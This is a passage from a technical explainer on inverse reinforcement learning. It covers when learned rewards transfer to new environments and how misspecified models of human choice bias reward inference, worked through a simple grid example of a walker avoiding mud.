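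Whether they do depends on how much the environments differ. If an action has the same effect in both, its equation still holds when we add the same function of state to V₁ and V₂. Only state-action pairs whose effects differ can rule out such a change, and each adds at most one constraint. The 100-cell grids must therefore differ in at least 99 state-action pairs, and even that may not be enough. One fallen tree changes only a few pairs, so it would leave most of the ambiguity in place.

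With a short list of features, one extra choice can be enough to determine the weights. If a is the weight of a step and b the weight of a mud cell, the log odds of a dry walk on the old map are 2β(a − b). On the shortcut map, where the muddy route has 3 steps and 1 mud cell and the dry route has 8 steps, they are β(5a − b). For the walker with w = 2 and β = 1, these log odds are 2 and −3. The only solution is a = −1 and b = −2, and no constant is left over because the walk ends at home. A second map with 5 steps and 3 mud cells on one route and 8 dry steps on the other would not have helped, because its log odds are 3β(a − b), which depend only on a − b, as on the old map.

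### Measuring how much two environments differ

These results address only whether a reward transfers exactly, and they assume that the learner knows the person's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions for approximate transfer from a finite number of demonstrations. It measures the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetermined.

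On the maps, each of these sets is a line. From walks on the old map, the learner can't tell whether the same amount has been added to both a and b, so the line points in the direction (1, 1). On the shortcut map it points along (1, 5), and on the detour map, where the routes are 4 steps and 2 mud cells or 9 dry steps, it points along (2, 5). The old map's line meets the shortcut map's line at 34 degrees and the detour map's line at 23 degrees. In each pair, the lines cross at the true weights. When the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

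Larger environments have several such angles. In a task that never ends, or that always has the same length, the smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal behavior in any environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use the second-smallest angle. If it is large enough, a reward learned from both environments transfers to any dynamics. They also show that a reward learned from only one environment transfers to a new one if even the largest angle between the two is small. Differences between environments therefore help a learner that sees several of them, but make transfer harder for one that sees only one.

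The second result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that there is no guarantee for even the smallest change, because the two results differ in how large the rewards can be. Villin and colleagues derive a related bound in which the unavoidable loss grows with the square of the largest weight the designer allows and with the square of the sine of the largest angle. If the limit on the weights is fixed, halving a small angle cuts this part of the bound to about a quarter. Without a limit, the weights can grow fast enough to cancel the benefit of a smaller angle, as they did in the icy example.

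### Transfer to one known target

Sometimes the designer cannot get a second set of demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has expert demonstrations from one environment, the source, and records of what actions lead to in another, the target. The records contain no rewards and need not come from an expert.

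Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the designer knows the average reward a reference policy earns in each state and fixes it in advance. This supplies the one number per state that the demonstrations cannot. In their medical simulation, the designer fixes the reward for giving no treatment. If that figure is wrong for the sickest patients, more data will bring the learner closer to the wrong reward. The paper states explicitly that it studies the learner's statistical behavior after someone has made this choice.

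Given this choice, the loss of the learned policy has an upper bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records from both environments. The bound becomes useless if good behaviour in the target leads to situations where the source data don't show how the expert acts.

The obvious method estimates the reward first and then uses it to plan in the target, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve both stages as a single problem, which removes the direct effect of that error. They tested this on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions, changing the clinical dynamics, discount factor and amount of randomness between source and target. With 2,500 source episodes, the joint method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the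 resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so most of the errors it corrected hardly affected which treatment the learner chose. All the methods compared learn a reward, so the experiment does not show whether any of them beats a copied policy.

### Choosing where to watch

If the designer can rearrange the environment, the learner can ask for demonstrations where they would help most. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a Bayesian version of this idea. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational person and multiplies the likelihoods of demonstrations from different environments, using each environment's own Q-values. It then looks for the environment T in which even the learner's best plan π has the highest expected loss:

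max over T of min over π of E[V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)],

where the expectation runs over the posterior for the reward R.

The learner has seen two dry walks and one muddy one on the old map. With the penalty per step fixed at 1 and β = 1, its posterior probabilities for w = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.05, 0.51, 0.37 and 0.07.

| Map | Muddy route | Dry route | Learner's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
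| Old | 4 steps, 2 mud cells | 6 steps | dry | 0.10 |
| Shortcut | 3 steps, 1 mud cell | 8 steps | muddy | 0 |
| Detour | 4 steps, 2 mud cells | 9 steps | muddy | 0.07 |
| All mud | 4 steps, 4 mud cells | 10 steps | muddy | 1.17 |

The learner requests a demonstration on the last map, where the better route is most uncertain. It does not request one on the shortcut map, because every value of w it considers leads to the same choice there. If the expected loss reaches zero in every available environment, the posterior mean is optimal in all of them, but this guarantee does not extend to other environments.

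In one example, the expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. A learner that always watched the same maze would see the expert reach only one goal, however many demonstrations it received. A learner that chose a new maze each time had located all three goals and most of the lava squares after three rounds.

Kleine Buening and colleagues gave no bound on how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin and colleagues later supplied one for a related method. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known level of randomness. The learner also knows the dynamics of each available environment. It proceeds as follows:

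1. Watch the person in each available environment in turn, until the first estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. Estimate the weights from all the demonstrations so far.
3. Calculate how much information another demonstration in each environment would add to what the learner already has.
4. Watch the person where the gain is largest, and return to step 2.

Information here means the curvature of the learner's loss. When every move succeeds, it is proportional to how much the feature totals vary from one walk to the next. Suppose a learner that knows neither a nor b has one walk from the old map and can ask for another on the shortcut or detour map. The detour map is about 2.4 times as good by the determinant of the combined information, the measure Villin and colleagues use in their main experiments. The shortcut map differs more from the old one in angle, but a walker with w = 2 and β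 = 1 takes the muddy route there 95 per cent of the time, so the learner would usually see what it already expected. On the detour map the split is 73 to 27. The calculation depends on the true weights, which the learner does not know, so the method starts with a round of passive observation.

### A shrinking error and a fixed one

The main theorem bounds the loss in any new environment by the sum of two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are

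d⋆·d_U/N + g⊥·B².

N is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent directions in the weights that the available environments together give information about. The quantity d⋆ measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to that information. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

The second term does not depend on N, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it. B is the largest size the designer allows for the list of weights, and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the training environments reveals. Watching the same environments in a better order cannot reduce the term either, and only a different set of environments can. If the new environment is one of the training environments, g⊥ is zero and the loss shrinks towards zero as N grows.

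The number of available environments affects the length of the passive phase but not the rate at which the loss shrinks afterwards. For a round-robin learner, which cycles through the environments, the researchers can guarantee only a loss proportional to the number of environments when only one is informative. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee when there are more environments than directions to learn. Their first experiment had 10 environments and 100 weights, so the theorem probably does not explain the gains they saw.

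### One hundred demonstrations, 1,000 new environments

In that experiment, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the training environments had fully predictable moves. The learner received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 new environments with random moves and recorded its loss in the worst one.

The experiments used two kinds of training set. In a uniformly diverse set, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, but the average difference was only about 2 degrees, measured by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's second angle. In an arbitrarily diverse set, the average was about 33 degrees, and some environments were much more isolated than others.

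| Method | Training environments | Loss × 100, uniform set | Loss × 100, arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward learning, round-robin | several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Active selection after a passive phase | several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
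| Active selection from the start | several | 2.86 | 12.63 |

GAIL is an adversarial imitation method, and RIME learns one policy meant to work under many dynamics. The means come from 20 runs, with standard errors of at most 0.42 overall and below 0.2 for cloning and for reward learning from one environment.

Reward learning from one environment did worse than cloning on both kinds of training set, which is direct evidence against the general claim that a reward transfers better than a copied policy. The reward learner did worse even though it could replan with the exact dynamics of each test environment, while the clone used the same policy everywhere. But a planner with a wrong reward will favor whatever that reward overvalues. On the shortcut map, for example, the learner that mistakenly gave each step a positive reward chose the longer route because it had more steps.

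The choice of features is part of the explanation. The researchers used one-hot features, which give each state-action pair its own weight, so learning about one pair gave the learner no information about any other. If a state was out of reach in the training environment but easy to reach in a test environment, the learner had no evidence about its rewards. With a feature for mud, by contrast, the learner could apply what it learned from a few mud cells on one map to every mud cell on the next. The experiment therefore tests reward learning under the conditions least favorable to it, and does not show how it would compare with cloning if a designer supplied a short, correct list of features.

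Most of the improvement on the uniform sets came from seeing several environments. RIME reduced the loss to 4.91, from 15.05 for cloning, without planning separately for each test environment, and reward learning reduced it to about 3. On the arbitrary sets, the choice of environments mattered much more. RIME did worse there than a clone of behaviour in one environment, and round-robin reward learning was barely better than the clone. Active selection reduced the loss by about a third compared with round-robin. It concentrated on environments similar to many others and on the most isolated one.

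The passive phase, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations because the length the theory requires depends on the unknown reward. On the arbitrary training sets, this gave a loss about 15 per cent higher than active selection from the start, while pure round-robin ended with about three times the loss.

The differences are small compared with the total reward. At the largest scale the experiment allows, random behaviour would collect almost 9 points over 100 steps, while a table entry of 15.05 means a loss of 0.15 points. The loss also includes the bonus for randomness in the person's objective, which favours a policy that spreads its choices across actions when it has little information. Because the table gives only the worst of 1,000 environments, reward learning from one environment could do better than cloning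 in a typical one.

### Mazes without a way out

The second experiment used 100 random mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. The simulated person earned reward by waiting in any of three goal cells, each with a different value. Active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a passive phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection also did better than round-robin with sets of only 5 or 20 mazes, but choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations did worse than round-robin.

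In about a third of the mazes, walls cut off every goal, and the active learner often chose one of these. With no goal in reach, the simulated person moves at random, so the learner infers that all the reachable cells are equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method would tend to avoid such mazes, because the expected loss is zero when no plan is better than any other.

How useful an unsolvable maze is depends heavily on the model of the person. Real people who found every goal blocked might stop, and the learner would infer that they like waiting where they are.

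### Evidence from roads

Route planning is a natural setting for testing transfer outside simulations, because roads close and tolls change while drivers' preferences may stay the same. The 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers tested a limited form of transfer. The drivers and road network were the same as in the training data, but the learned weights predicted trips to new destinations, which change the best turn at many junctions.

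Tran and colleagues searched the transport literature up to 15 August 2026. They found the strongest evidence for planning across whole road networks, context-dependent rewards, learning from incomplete trips and generating daily schedules. Evidence remained limited for real interventions and for transfer from one network to another. They also distinguish tests of prediction, transfer and reward recovery, which are easy to confuse. Predicting unseen trips on the same network measures prediction for the same people and roads. Testing transfer requires a change of setting, and checking whether a method has recovered the right reward requires either an intervention or data whose true reward is known.

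A copied policy, such as a neural network that predicts the next turn accurately under normal conditions, may fail to reach the destination after a road closure or may send drivers to the wrong alternatives. A planner with a learned reward and an up-to-date map will at least find a route that exists. Drivers might not take that route, however, because the learned reward may describe something other than their preferences.

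An early driving test by Levine and colleagues in 2010 used a stretch of highway that was missing from the training data, but it was run in a simulator. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from 2020, in which Toyer and colleagues found that methods for learning rewards tend to specialise to the dynamics of the demonstrations and can fail after minor changes. A more direct test would be to learn drivers' rewards on real roads before a planned closure, then compare the detours drivers take with those predicted by the learned rewards and by a policy copied from the same trips.

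## What happens when people are not Boltzmann-rational

A learned reward can also misrepresent a person's preferences because the learner has the wrong model of how the person chooses. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for random slips but not for systematic errors. Someone who misjudges an action's consequences may take the worse action most of the time. A learner that assumes the person usually picks the better action by their own preferences then becomes more confident in the wrong reward as it sees more demonstrations.

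### A walker who looks three steps ahead

Suppose two routes home both take 6 steps. The puddle route starts with one muddy cell and is dry after that. The swamp route starts with three dry cells and ends with three muddy ones. With a penalty of 1 per step and an additional penalty of w per muddy cell, the puddle route is worth −6 − w and the swamp route −6 − 3w. A walker with w = 2 should take the puddle route, which is worth −8 instead of −12.

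Now suppose this walker looks only three steps ahead. Over those three steps, the puddle route is worth −5 and the swamp route −3, because the swamp is further away than that. With β = 1, the walker sets off towards the swamp 88 per cent of the time.

A learner that assumes the walker has full foresight models the log odds of the swamp route as −2w. When the observed log odds are 2, it wrongly infers that w = −1, meaning that the walker likes mud, when the walker dislikes mud but failed to foresee it.

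Restricting w to sensible values does not help. If the learner considers only w = 0, 1, 2 and 3, equally likely at first, and sees nine walks through the swamp and one past the puddle, it becomes almost certain that w = 0. The probability of the true value, w = 2, falls from 1 in 4 to about 2 in 10 trillion.

### Other systematic errors

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes many such errors as changes to one part of the Bellman equation. A short-sighted person stops adding up rewards too early or discounts them too steeply. A person with false beliefs uses the wrong dynamics. For example, people often overestimate their control over chance events. The paper models this by raising every transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, a person treats a 10 per cent chance of slipping as a chance of about 1 per cent.

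On the icy version of the two-route map, a walker on the dry route enters 0.5 mud cells on average. A walker with w = 1.2 who does not know about the ice values the dry route at −6 and the muddy one at −6.4, and takes the dry route 60 per cent of the time. The dry route is really worth −6.6, so the walker chooses the worse route more often than not. A learner whose model includes the ice, and assumes that the walker knows about it, infers that w = 1.6 instead of 1.2.

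Attitudes to risk and loss can distort the estimate in either direction. A pessimist gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. Chan and colleagues model this by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and then rescaling, with a negative ω for pessimists. For example, an icy step might have a 10 per cent chance of ending in mud, which gives a reward of −3 instead of −1. With ω = −1, the pessimist acts as if the chance were 45 per cent. A learner that uses the correct 10 per cent has to set w to about 9, instead of its true value of 2, to account for the pessimist's reluctance to take the step.

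People may also be insensitive to the size of a loss. Chan and colleagues borrow from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, and replace a loss of r with c·log(1 + r). A step then feels like a loss of c·log 2, and a mud cell with w = 2 feels like a loss of c·log 4, which is twice as much instead of three times. On the original two-route map, each route has a total loss of 6c·log 2, so the walker is indifferent and the learner infers w = 1. The constant c, which measures aversion to losses, has the same effect as β on this map because every reward is a loss.

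Some people depart from the model on purpose, like the parent who always goes around the mud to teach a child. Others do not know all their options. A walker who has never heard of the dry route will always walk through the mud, even if they hate it. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that a learner's errors about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

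### When the learner still gets the best policy right

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to. They assume unlimited demonstrations and, in their main results, place no restriction on the reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice then finds a reward with the right optimal policies if, in each state, the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other. If several actions tie for best, the person must take them equally often.

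The learner looks for Q-values whose softmax reproduces the observed action frequencies, so the action the person takes most often in a state gets the highest Q-value there. The learner's optimal policy is therefore correct in exactly the states where that action really is the best one, whatever rule produced the other frequencies.

The parent who always avoids the mud passes this test, except that the parent never takes the muddy path. Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms to treat never taking it as taking it rarely. The learner overestimates w but still goes around the mud. The short-sighted walker fails the test, and a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model can fail it too, because they may prefer a worse action that leads to many nearly equal choices.

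A learner can identify the best policy and still rank the alternatives wrongly. On the map with the 8-step dry loop, the correct ranking for a walker with w = 3 is the short dry route (−6), the loop (−8), then the mud (−10). Suppose the walker takes these routes 80, 5 and 15 per cent of the time. Assuming β = 1, the learner infers a weight of −1.39 per step and −2.22 per mud cell. It ranks the short dry route first but places the mud above the loop, because it estimates the penalty for a mud cell at 1.6 steps instead of 3.

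The full ranking is guaranteed only if the learner's sole mistake is the value of β. The maximum causal entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness, and a learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error.

These guarantees also require that the assumed model can reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, and a model with only a few features may not be able to. Suppose a walker with w = 2 takes the dry route on 51 per cent of walks on the original two-route map. On the earlier detour map, where the muddy route is better for this walker, they take the muddy route on 99 per cent of walks. The walker takes the better route more often on both maps, but at β = 1 no single w fits both percentages. With equally many walks on each map, the best fit is w ≈ 0.95, which makes the learner wrongly prefer the muddy route on the original map. If the learner also estimates β,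 it can match both percentages with β ≈ 1.5 and w ≈ 1.01, and it chooses correctly on both maps.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

The 2023 paper also showed that a learner with the wrong discount factor γ or the wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to find exactly the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a nearly correct γ or nearly correct dynamics may not give a nearly correct ranking, although they had previously presumed otherwise.

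Error here is the distance between rewards introduced in the previous section, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a learner with an error of 0.5 has learned practically nothing. If γ or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, no model that ignores potential shaping or redistribution can guarantee an error below 0.5.

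The proof uses the same mechanism as the transfer theorems. Two people with nearly opposite goals can behave identically under one discount factor. Given this behaviour, a learner returns a single reward, whose distances from the two true rewards must add up to almost 1, so the error is about 0.5 or more for at least one of the people. This argument works when the rewards are compared at any discount factor except the person's own. At the person's own discount factor, the error comes from the learner's candidate rewards, because rewards it treats as equivalent may rank the policies in opposite ways.

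The discount factor γ is hard to choose correctly in practice. Skalse and Abate note that studies differ fairly widely in their estimates of how steeply people discount future rewards.

They also proved that arbitrarily small changes to the observed policy can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. The simplest case is a person who hardly cares about anything. If the true reward is tiny, reversing its sign changes an action's probability from, say, 50.1 per cent to 49.9 per cent, and even a slight error in measuring the policy can hide the difference. Requiring the reward to have a minimum size does not solve the problem, because nearly all of that size may come from shaping terms that do not affect choices.

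Using only a few features can make the learner much less sensitive to wrong assumptions about the human. Suppose a walker with w = 2 and β = 1 discounts with γ = 0.9 on the two-route map, while the learner assumes γ = 1. The learner infers w = 2.09, close to the true value, because a single penalty for mud cannot represent the alternative rewards used in the proofs.

### When a small error in the model stays small

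Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far the inferred reward weights can be from the true ones when the choice model is slightly wrong. They studied learners that pick the most likely set of weights, and measured the choice model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

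Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the learner's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred weights. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, yet the squared error in the weights is more than half the largest value possible. This person follows the model almost everywhere but overvalues tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the person would seldom choose an action inside them, so the overall divergence from the model stays small. But the recorded actions have the highest probability density, and the learner draws the wrong conclusion from them. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice because it has to fit the particular recording.

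Their positive result assumes that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in the weights, meaning it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the divergence.

With unlimited demonstrations, the proof takes only a few lines. Write p for the person's actual choice probabilities, π_w for the model's probabilities under weights w, and D for the divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The learner picks the weights ŵ that minimise D(p, π_w). Strong concavity means that moving away from this minimum to the true weights w* must increase the divergence by at least a certain amount:

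D(p, π_w*) ≥ D(p, π_ŵ) + (c/2)·‖w* − ŵ‖².

A divergence is never negative, so dropping the first term on the right gives ‖w* − ŵ‖² ≤ (2/c)·D(p, π_w*). Hong and colleagues require both the person's policy and the model to be log-concave, but this version of the argument requires only the model to be.

On the two-route map with β = 1 and w between 0 and 3, c is about 0.07. Suppose a walker with w = 2 takes the dry route 80 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 88. The divergence is 0.027, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.87 in w. The actual error is 0.31. The short-sighted walker at the swamp does not contradict the bound, because the divergence there is about 3.2, or about 120 times as large, and the bound therefore allows a much larger error.

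Log-concavity requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a weight increases does not become more attractive again as the weight keeps increasing. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is best when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The earlier walker, who turned right either to climb or to descend, is another counterexample. Skalse and Abate call the assumption "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

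Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for people with false beliefs about the dynamics or the wrong discount factor. In both cases the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake, but the constants are very large. One of their experiments used a grid with five actions, a reward of 3 at the goal and γ = 0.98. For that grid, the formula multiplies an error in the transition probabilities by 75,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

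The simulations were more reassuring than these constants. On three grids, an agent could head for a distant goal past lava or take a nearer, smaller reward, and 30 per cent of its moves went in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues made the simulated person either underestimate how often this happened or discount future rewards too steeply. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

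### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues then tested their result with human data. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The only unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which differed between three versions of the game. The researchers pooled the ten players' recordings, trained a behaviour clone on them, and treated the clone as the true human policy.

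The players systematically failed to allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was not in the middle. A learner that assumes near-optimal play will therefore tend to infer that the pad is closer to where they crashed than it is.

The researchers gave the learner a series of models of the player, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the clone. As the clone's share increased, both the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell. A small error in the model never produced a large error in the reward. The pattern was the same when they kept the learner's model near-optimal and varied the demonstrator instead.

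This evidence is useful because the researchers knew the true reward and the players' mistakes were real. But it covers only one unknown number, and pooling the ten players into one clone hides any differences between them. The mixtures are also an easy test because each step moves the model directly towards the human policy, whereas a researcher improving a model of people may correct one bias and leave another untouched.

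### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of weights, while Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank the available policies. The two measures can give opposite results. Doubling every weight can produce a large distance without changing the ranking. If all the weights are very small, reversing their signs produces only a small distance but reverses the ranking.

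Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of weights fits the demonstrations best. Strong concavity guarantees this because the fit gets worse in every direction away from those weights. In Skalse and Abate's setting, shaping and redistribution leave many rewards that fit equally well, so the curvature c is zero in the directions that connect them, and Hong and colleagues' bound becomes infinite. The theorems therefore apply to different learners. The bound gives some protection against small modelling errors to a designer who uses a few features that can be distinguished from the demonstrations, but none to a designer who gives every transition its own reward.

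The two papers agree that even a slight error in the reward can cause a large loss in some new environments. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the weights because performance cannot be bounded without knowing where the learner will act.

### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A learner that accounts for a person's bias can sometimes infer more from that person than from a rational one. In the swamp example, a learner that models the walker as looking three steps ahead equates the log odds of the swamp route with w, and correctly infers that w = 2. Each walk gives about 1.5 times as much information about w as a walk by someone with full foresight and the same β, who would go past the puddle 98 per cent of the time.

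Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with exact Bayesian updating on 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. With enough data, a learner that knew the human's bias could learn more from a biased human than from a perfectly rational one. This held at some setting of every type of bias they tried except the one based on prospect theory. Moderate optimism helped the learner most, followed by a tendency to see the world as more random than it is, and then by Boltzmann-rational noise with β = 10.

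In a simulated driving task, a driver had to merge between two cars, and the learner had to tell four possible rewards apart. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner's typical probability for the true reward stayed at about 25 per cent. Drivers who planned only 3 steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, which raised the typical probability to about 50 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot.

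Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice when the person had some other bias did far more harm than the biases themselves. The learner often ended up worse off than if it had kept its prior, as in the swamp example. The assumed β of 10 may have caused part of this damage by making the learner overconfident.

The learner often did much better once it had the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. A learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. However, this does not always work. At the swamp, the walker looks three steps ahead, and the estimate depends on how far the learner thinks the walker looks:

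| Steps ahead the learner assumes | Inferred w (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 4 | undetermined |
| 5 | −2 |
| 6 (full foresight) | −1 |

A learner that assumes five steps models the right type of bias but makes a larger error than one that ignores the bias. With four steps, both routes appear to contain one mud cell, so the walks provide no evidence about w.

Chan and colleagues simulated all of their demonstrators. They explain that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered, and that nobody can observe a person's true reward to check the inferred reward against it. An experimenter who asks people about their rewards has to make assumptions about how biases affect the answers.

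### Estimating β or bounding the loss

The simplest remedy is to estimate β along with the reward. This helps when people are noisier or more consistent than the assumed β implies. It cannot correct a systematic error, because any positive β still makes the best action the most probable. In the swamp example, if the learner rules out negative values of w, β = 0 fits best, and the learner infers that the walker chooses at random. This is wrong, but safer than inferring with certainty that the walker does not mind mud. If w may be negative, the learner infers that the walker likes mud.

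Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that giving each demonstrator a separate β is not enough either. They construct data from which another method recovers the right answer almost exactly, while the maximum entropy method keeps an error of fixed size. The other method does not model how demonstrators choose. The designer states only an upper bound on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward consistent with all of these bounds.

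Suppose the designer states that the short-sighted walker loses at most 4 points per walk on average. With the step penalty fixed at 1, any w between about −16.8 and 2.3 is possible. This range includes the true value but is very wide. Now add a far-sighted walker with the same w, who takes the dry route on the original map 88 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.5 points. Only values between about 0.7 and 2.3 satisfy both limits.

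Kim and colleagues prove that each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. They also prove that the learner can recover the right rewards even if nobody's behaviour is close to optimal, provided the demonstrations are varied enough. But the designer has to get the limits right. If the designer had assumed that the short-sighted walker lost at most 1 point, the learner would have ruled out every w above 0.57, including the true value.

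### Modelling a particular bias

A designer who knows what kind of mistake people make can build it into the likelihood. According to Skalse and Abate, Evans and colleagues (2016) did this for people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and Singh and colleagues (2018) did it for risk-sensitive people. Hong and colleagues cite Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), whose learner inferred people's false beliefs about the dynamics and so estimated their rewards more accurately.

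Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled people's habit of planning in large chunks. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. If they take the taxi, a standard learner may infer that they enjoy taxi rides.

One model adds familiar routines to the available actions and applies the Boltzmann rule to the whole list. The learner sees only the individual actions, so it adds up the probabilities of every way to divide them into routines. In one example, the learner must infer which streets a taxi driver enjoys, but the driver reaches a landmark by first driving to a familiar place next to it. Standard Bayesian inference gives poor answers because it attributes the detours to the driver's enjoyment of the streets along them, while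 the model with routines remains accurate.

Cundy and Filan also used human data from Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Including routines made the learner considerably better at predicting which article a player was heading for. In the taxi example, the advantage remained when the learner had only a vague idea of which routines were available. However, the number of ways to divide a demonstration into routines can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the method is hard to apply to large problems. A predicted target is easier to check than an inferred reward, because the game records the actual target.

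### Learning the bias from data

The designer could instead let the learner work out people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, there will always be degenerate solutions if a learner infers both the reward and the choice model from a single stream of data and prefers the simplest combined explanation.

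On the two-route map, three different explanations give the same probabilities for a walker who takes the dry route 88 per cent of the time. The walker may lose 1 point per step and 2 more per mud cell, and choose sensibly with β = 1. The walker may instead gain 1 point per step and 2 more per mud cell, and choose badly with β = −1, preferring whichever route is worth less. Or the walker may have no preferences and take the dry route that often out of habit.

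A preference for short descriptions does not favour the sensible explanation, because reversing two signs barely lengthens a description and the third explanation needs no reward at all. The same preference counts against a realistic account of human biases, which would be long.

The learner cannot work out both a person's rewards and how the person responds to them from more demonstrations of the same kind, or from demonstrations of many different tasks. If it reverses the reward in every task and the person's response to rewards, all its predictions stay the same. The learner needs information that does not come from the behaviour it is trying to explain.

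The designer can supply this information by assuming that people usually do what is best for them. This assumption rules out the walker with β = −1, and Skalse and Abate's learner finds the right optimal policies under the same condition. The assumption fails wherever a bias is strong enough that people usually choose the worse action, as at the swamp.

Alternatively, researchers can watch people in a task where the reward is already known. In Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues knew where the pad was, so they could see that players misjudged gravity. A learner could then use a model of this mistake to infer the pad's position in versions of the game where it is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule this out, because the learner infers the bias and the reward from different data. However, the approach requires people to make the same mistakes in both settings.

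In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge of the bias. Chan and colleagues report that the method did only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann-rational choice, and that Shah's team attributed this to their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method. In Chan and colleagues' own simulations, which used exact planning and the correct bias, the improvement over assuming Boltzmann-rational choice was large. This suggests that an accurate model of a person's biases would be useful, but it doesn't show that a learner could discover one from demonstrations.

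## Acting and asking questions under the remaining uncertainty

Even with the right model of a person's mistakes, a learner usually ends up with a range of possible reward weights. If it keeps only the most probable weights, it can find the best plan for them, but it can't estimate how much that plan might lose if they are wrong. It can estimate this loss if it keeps the full posterior.

After the three walks at the fork, the learner narrowly preferred a path of 4 muddy cells to one of 10 dry steps. The muddy path loses nothing if w is 0 or 1, but it loses 2 points if w = 2 and 6 points if w = 3. Under the posterior, there is a 93 per cent probability that the loss is 2 points or less. A learner that kept only the most probable value, w = 1, would have expected no loss.

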